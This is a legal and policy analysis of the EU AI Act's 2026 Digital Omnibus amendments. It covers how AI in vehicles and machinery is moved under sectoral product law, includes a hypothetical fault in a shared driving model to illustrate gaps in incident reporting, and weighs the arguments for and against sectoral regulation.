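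It is doubtful that the legislators wanted this. According to recital 31 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), national authorities should remain responsible in particular where there is "specific sectoral supervision". Vehicle authorities supervise brakes and driving software, but they have no special expertise in checking whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine. This suggests reading the exception more narrowly, as covering only AI that affects the vehicle's approval. However, Article 75(1) does not limit the exception to high-risk systems or safety components, so its wording supports leaving supervision to the national authorities.

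### A fault in a shared model

Three shuttle makers each have 1,500 driverless vehicles on the road, all using driving software based on the same general-purpose model with systemic risk. In low evening sun, the model sometimes fails to recognise a cyclist pulling a child trailer. Nobody notices until October, when the sun is low during the evening rush hour.

Each of the three makers normally records two near misses with cyclists a month, and in October each records four. If near misses occur independently, a maker has a 14% chance of recording four or more in an ordinary month, so it may well dismiss the rise as chance. The three fleets together have only a 2% chance of recording twelve or more. Anyone who saw all the figures would be suspicious, but the makers are competitors and may not share them, and the authorities may not learn of near misses until the yearly reports.

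Then a shuttle hits a trailer and injures a child. The shuttle's maker must notify the vehicle authorities and the Commission without delay. The AI Act does not require it to report the collision, because the Act's rule on serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply to vehicles. The vehicle regulation also does not expressly require it to tell the model provider or the other two makers.

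The model provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it can report only those it knows about. If the shuttle maker follows legal advice not to tell the provider about an accident, the provider may first learn of it from the news. By then, the Commission may have had the maker's notification under vehicle law for days, but neither Article 55 nor the vehicle regulation obliges the officials who receive it to pass it on to the AI Office. If the shared model had no systemic risk, or could only drive, Article 55 would not require its provider to report anything.

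The vehicle authorities and the Commission can order the manufacturers to correct or recall the shuttles, but they can order the model provider to do so only if it holds an approval itself, for example for the driving system. The manufacturers could switch off the software or restrict the shuttles to daylight hours, but they may be unable to repair someone else's model.

The Commission's powers over the model provider fit this case badly. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's online text, it can request three kinds of measures:

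- **Compliance with Article 53.** If the provider knew about the weakness and left it out of the documentation, the Commission could demand better documentation. That would warn the shuttle makers but would not repair the model.
- **Mitigation of a systemic risk.** The Commission must first have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about such a risk at EU level.
- **Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.** The article sets no separate condition for this, beyond the general one that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

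It is debatable whether the fault is a systemic risk. It has spread through the value chain to three manufacturers, and Recital 110 mentions major accidents. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could also overlook a trailer. The Commission could argue that the manufacturers trusted the model with driving only because it was so capable, but it would probably struggle to defend this in court, because that reasoning would make almost any fault in an advanced model a systemic risk.

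Withdrawing the model would end its sale to hospitals, banks and schools because of a problem with bicycle trailers, which would hardly be proportionate. The Commission could perhaps request a narrower restriction, such as ending sales for use in vehicles, but it is unclear under Article 93 whether it may do so for a risk that is not systemic. The provider would probably fix the model without an order, since three customers could not run their shuttles at dusk until it did. Those customers might have to wait, however, if they accounted for a tiny share of its revenue.

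## The 2026 amendment that moved machinery onto the vehicle route

The AI Act leaves the shuttle to type-approval law because the legislators put the vehicle laws in Section B of Annex I. In July 2026 they moved machinery law there too. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a warehouse forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. Under the 2024 text, the Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight would have applied directly to the forklift's software if it was high-risk. They will now apply to the forklift only through machinery law. That law still relies on general requirements and harmonised standards, in the New Approach style, so the old division between the two traditions of product law cannot explain the move.

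### From the Commission's proposal to the deal

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 19 November 2025, did not move any products. It mainly postponed the high-risk rules, simplified some duties and gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems. It also added real-world testing for Section B products, based on voluntary agreements between the Commission and Member States. The final Article 60a replaced those agreements with national frameworks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

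Four weeks later, the Commission proposed a much larger change in a separate health package. The package, dated 16 December, would move medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, from Section A to Section B. *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls this "a critical turning point". The association wanted the same treatment for every product in Section A, and named machinery and radio equipment in particular. In March, several business organisations jointly asked the Parliament and the Council to regulate AI through sectoral laws wherever EU product safety law already applies.

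The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Council largely kept the Commission's proposal. The Commission had linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but the Council preferred fixed dates. None of the changes Niestadt lists moved a product to a different route.

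The Parliament went much further. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 26 March, deleted Section A and added all its laws to Section B. They cover twelve kinds of product:

- machinery, lifts, cableways and pressure equipment;
- toys, recreational boats, gas appliances and radio equipment;
- protective equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres;
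- medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices.

The Act's high-risk requirements would then have applied directly only to the uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

Negotiators for the Parliament and Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light from European Parliament’s competent committees* (2026). The deal moved only machinery out of Section A and left the other eleven kinds of product there. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described it that day as a loosening of industry's duties. On 16 June the Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to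 57, with 174 abstentions. This was much less support than the Parliament's own position had received, though members were also voting on the delays and a new ban.

### Why only machinery?

Recital 42 of the amending regulation says that applying machinery law and the AI Act together "might lead to overlaps", and refers to the "specific nature" of the machinery sector. It does not explain how machinery such as forklifts differs in this respect from lifts or gas boilers. But Recital 37 states that the Act's requirements complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them".

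Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. That seems plausible, but radio equipment and medical devices also had supporters and were not moved. The result looks more like a compromise between Parliament, which wanted to move everything, and the Council, which had not asked for any move.

The negotiators also had little time. Without an amendment, the high-risk rules for Annex III uses would have applied from 2 August 2026. In February, DIGITALEUROPE had warned that this deadline would make the legislators choose speed over quality, and asked them to adopt the delay to those rules separately. By its figures, an EU law took about 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 term, and the AI Act took 39. The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature.

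### How machinery law will take over the AI requirements

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, lists the health and safety requirements for machines in its own Annex III. Under the amended Article 8, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to this list. These acts must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, provide a level of protection consistent with it, and apply by 2 August 2028.

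In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, gives examples of the AI concerned, such as a vision system that detects people. It expects that a manufacturer will, in principle, need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI, but says the real effect will depend on the Commission's delegated acts.

The machinery clause is stronger than the vehicle clause in almost every respect, and the Parliament's March plan differed from both:

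| | Vehicles | Machinery | Parliament's March plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the requirements into product law? | Certain Commission acts, if it adopts any | Delegated acts that the Commission must adopt | The amended product laws themselves |
| Which articles of the AI Act? | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | 8 to 15 |
| How closely must the rules follow them? | "Taken into account" | "Reflected", with consistent protection | The same requirements, which the Commission may not exceed |
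| Deadline for the Commission | None | 2 August 2028 | None |

The four extra articles for machinery cover the maker's quality management system, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Ståhl and Romani's forklift leaves no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Rules that properly reflected the Act's articles on logs would help investigators find out which was at fault.

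The Parliament's plan would have weakened protection less than the deletion of Section A suggests. In each product law, the AI requirements would have been "deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements", so a toy maker's duties would not have depended on a later Commission act. But the plan left out the four extra articles and would have stopped the Commission from going beyond the AI Act, even if a sector needed stricter rules. In addition, five of the twelve laws were directives, which normally bind companies only after each Member State has put them into national law.

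### If the Commission is late

The Parliament or the Council can block the machinery rules by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. To leave time for this, the Commission would have to adopt them by early April 2028. Manufacturers would then have only four months to prepare. DIGITALEUROPE says industry typically needs at least twelve months after standards are published, so mid-2027 would be a more sensible target.

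If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to forklifts in the meantime. The Parliament or a Member State could sue the Commission for failing to act, but a judgment could take years.

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A system that meets them is presumed to comply with the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani accept that this gives some continuity, but argue that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". They are right that the presumption has limits, because those requirements won't exist until the Commission adopts the delegated acts, and only one of the AI Act's standards has been published so far.

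### Article 2(13) and the products left in Section A

For lifts, toys and medical devices, the legislators chose a different way to reduce duplication. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific requirements of the AI Act where a Section A law already provides equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. These limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems and requirements the limits cover, and under what conditions.

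Suppose medical device law already requires the maker of an AI scanner to run a quality management system as strict as the one in Article 17. The Commission could then exempt the maker from the matching parts of Article 17. It could not exempt the maker from Article 10 just because the law requires the scanner to be safe, since a law that deals only with injuries would hardly replace that article's checks for bias.

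The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the duties of hospitals and other deployers in Article 26 or the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73.

Article 2(13) also makes delay less dangerous. If the Commission does nothing, the Act applies to the scanner in full from August 2028 and the manufacturer pays for any duplication, whereas the AI requirements stay out of the product laws for the forklift and the shuttle, and workers and pedestrians bear the risk. The Commission will probably also face more pressure to act on scanners, since manufacturers would benefit directly from lighter duties.

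### The case for sectoral rules

DIGITALEUROPE argues that applying the AI Act alongside product law creates structural problems. Manufacturers do not know how AI standards will fit with product standards. Testing organisations may be unable or unwilling to qualify under a second law, which would create bottlenecks. Sectoral law could adapt the AI Act's requirements to particular machines and keep the existing approval procedures.

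The argument about standards seems strong. A general rule on accuracy does not specify how reliably a forklift's camera must detect a crouching worker in a dark warehouse, and forklift experts are well placed to decide that.

The complaint about double assessment is weaker. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a Section A manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, and the AI requirements form part of that assessment. The Omnibus also lets testing organisations submit a single application for both laws where the product law provides for one. Ståhl and Romani similarly say that the Act already had ways to prevent administrative duplication.

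The Commission's estimate of the savings also does not support moving products. The Commission expected its proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, but more than half of that would come from changing the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The estimate could not include savings from moving machinery, because the proposal left machinery in Section A.

### The case against them

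Ståhl and Romani criticise the "unnecessary fragmentation of the EU's AI safety architecture". Suppose one company sells the same person-detecting software to makers of chairlifts, forklifts and shuttles. If the software is high-risk, the AI Act will apply directly to the chairlift. For the forklift, machinery law must reflect the Act's requirements, while for the shuttle, the Commission need only take them into account. A person the software fails to detect could be hurt just as badly in all three cases.

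They also object that the transfer leaves a gap until August 2028. Most of this gap comes from the postponement of the high-risk rules, which will not apply to Section A products until then either. Their concern about the period after that date is more serious, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over the safeguards.

Some safeguards could easily be lost. The new rules will be "health and safety requirements", a category that doesn't easily fit protection against discrimination. The list of articles for the rules to reflect also omits Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at the workplace. Other laws may give workers similar rights, but the machinery clause does not require the Commission to preserve this one.

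The Standing Committee of European Doctors raised a related concern about medical devices, warning that revising sectoral laws could make the Act's high-risk safeguards inapplicable, according to the European Union's parliamentary researchers. The Omnibus did not settle this, because the Commission's plan for medical devices is a separate proposal. If the Parliament and the Council adopted that plan with a clause like the one for vehicles, a diagnostic system could lose much more protection than the forklift.

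Some critics think high-risk AI is overregulated. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) takes this view in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for the delays, which leave the requirements themselves in place. It fits machinery less well, because the Commission now has to write new rules and has some discretion over their content.

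*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial commentary, concludes that protection for machinery "is not dropped, it is relocated". This will be true only once the Commission has adopted good delegated acts. A sectoral approach can protect people as well as the AI Act does, but the law should keep the Act's requirements in force until the sectoral rules are ready. The legislators could have done this by making the transfer of machinery conditional on those rules.

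### What changed for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the compute presumption and the systemic-risk duties are unchanged, and those duties still have no numeric limit.

Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. Under the amended Article 56(6), it instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Recital 41 justifies this change by the codes' "limited legal effect". Providers can still rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission can impose common rules under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

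Most of the other changes concern AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office now supervises many of these systems alone. According to the European Union's published text, the Office can inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It is also responsible for assessing such systems before sale if they are high-risk and need a third-party check, as some facial recognition systems do.

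The Omnibus also allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful biases, but it does not require them to look for such biases.

The European Parliament wanted a recital asking the AI Office to keep organised records of its communications with providers of systemic-risk models, but the corresponding final recital omits this request. Legislators probably had less reason to reopen the chapter on models, because its duties already applied and providers had a finished Code of Practice, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards.
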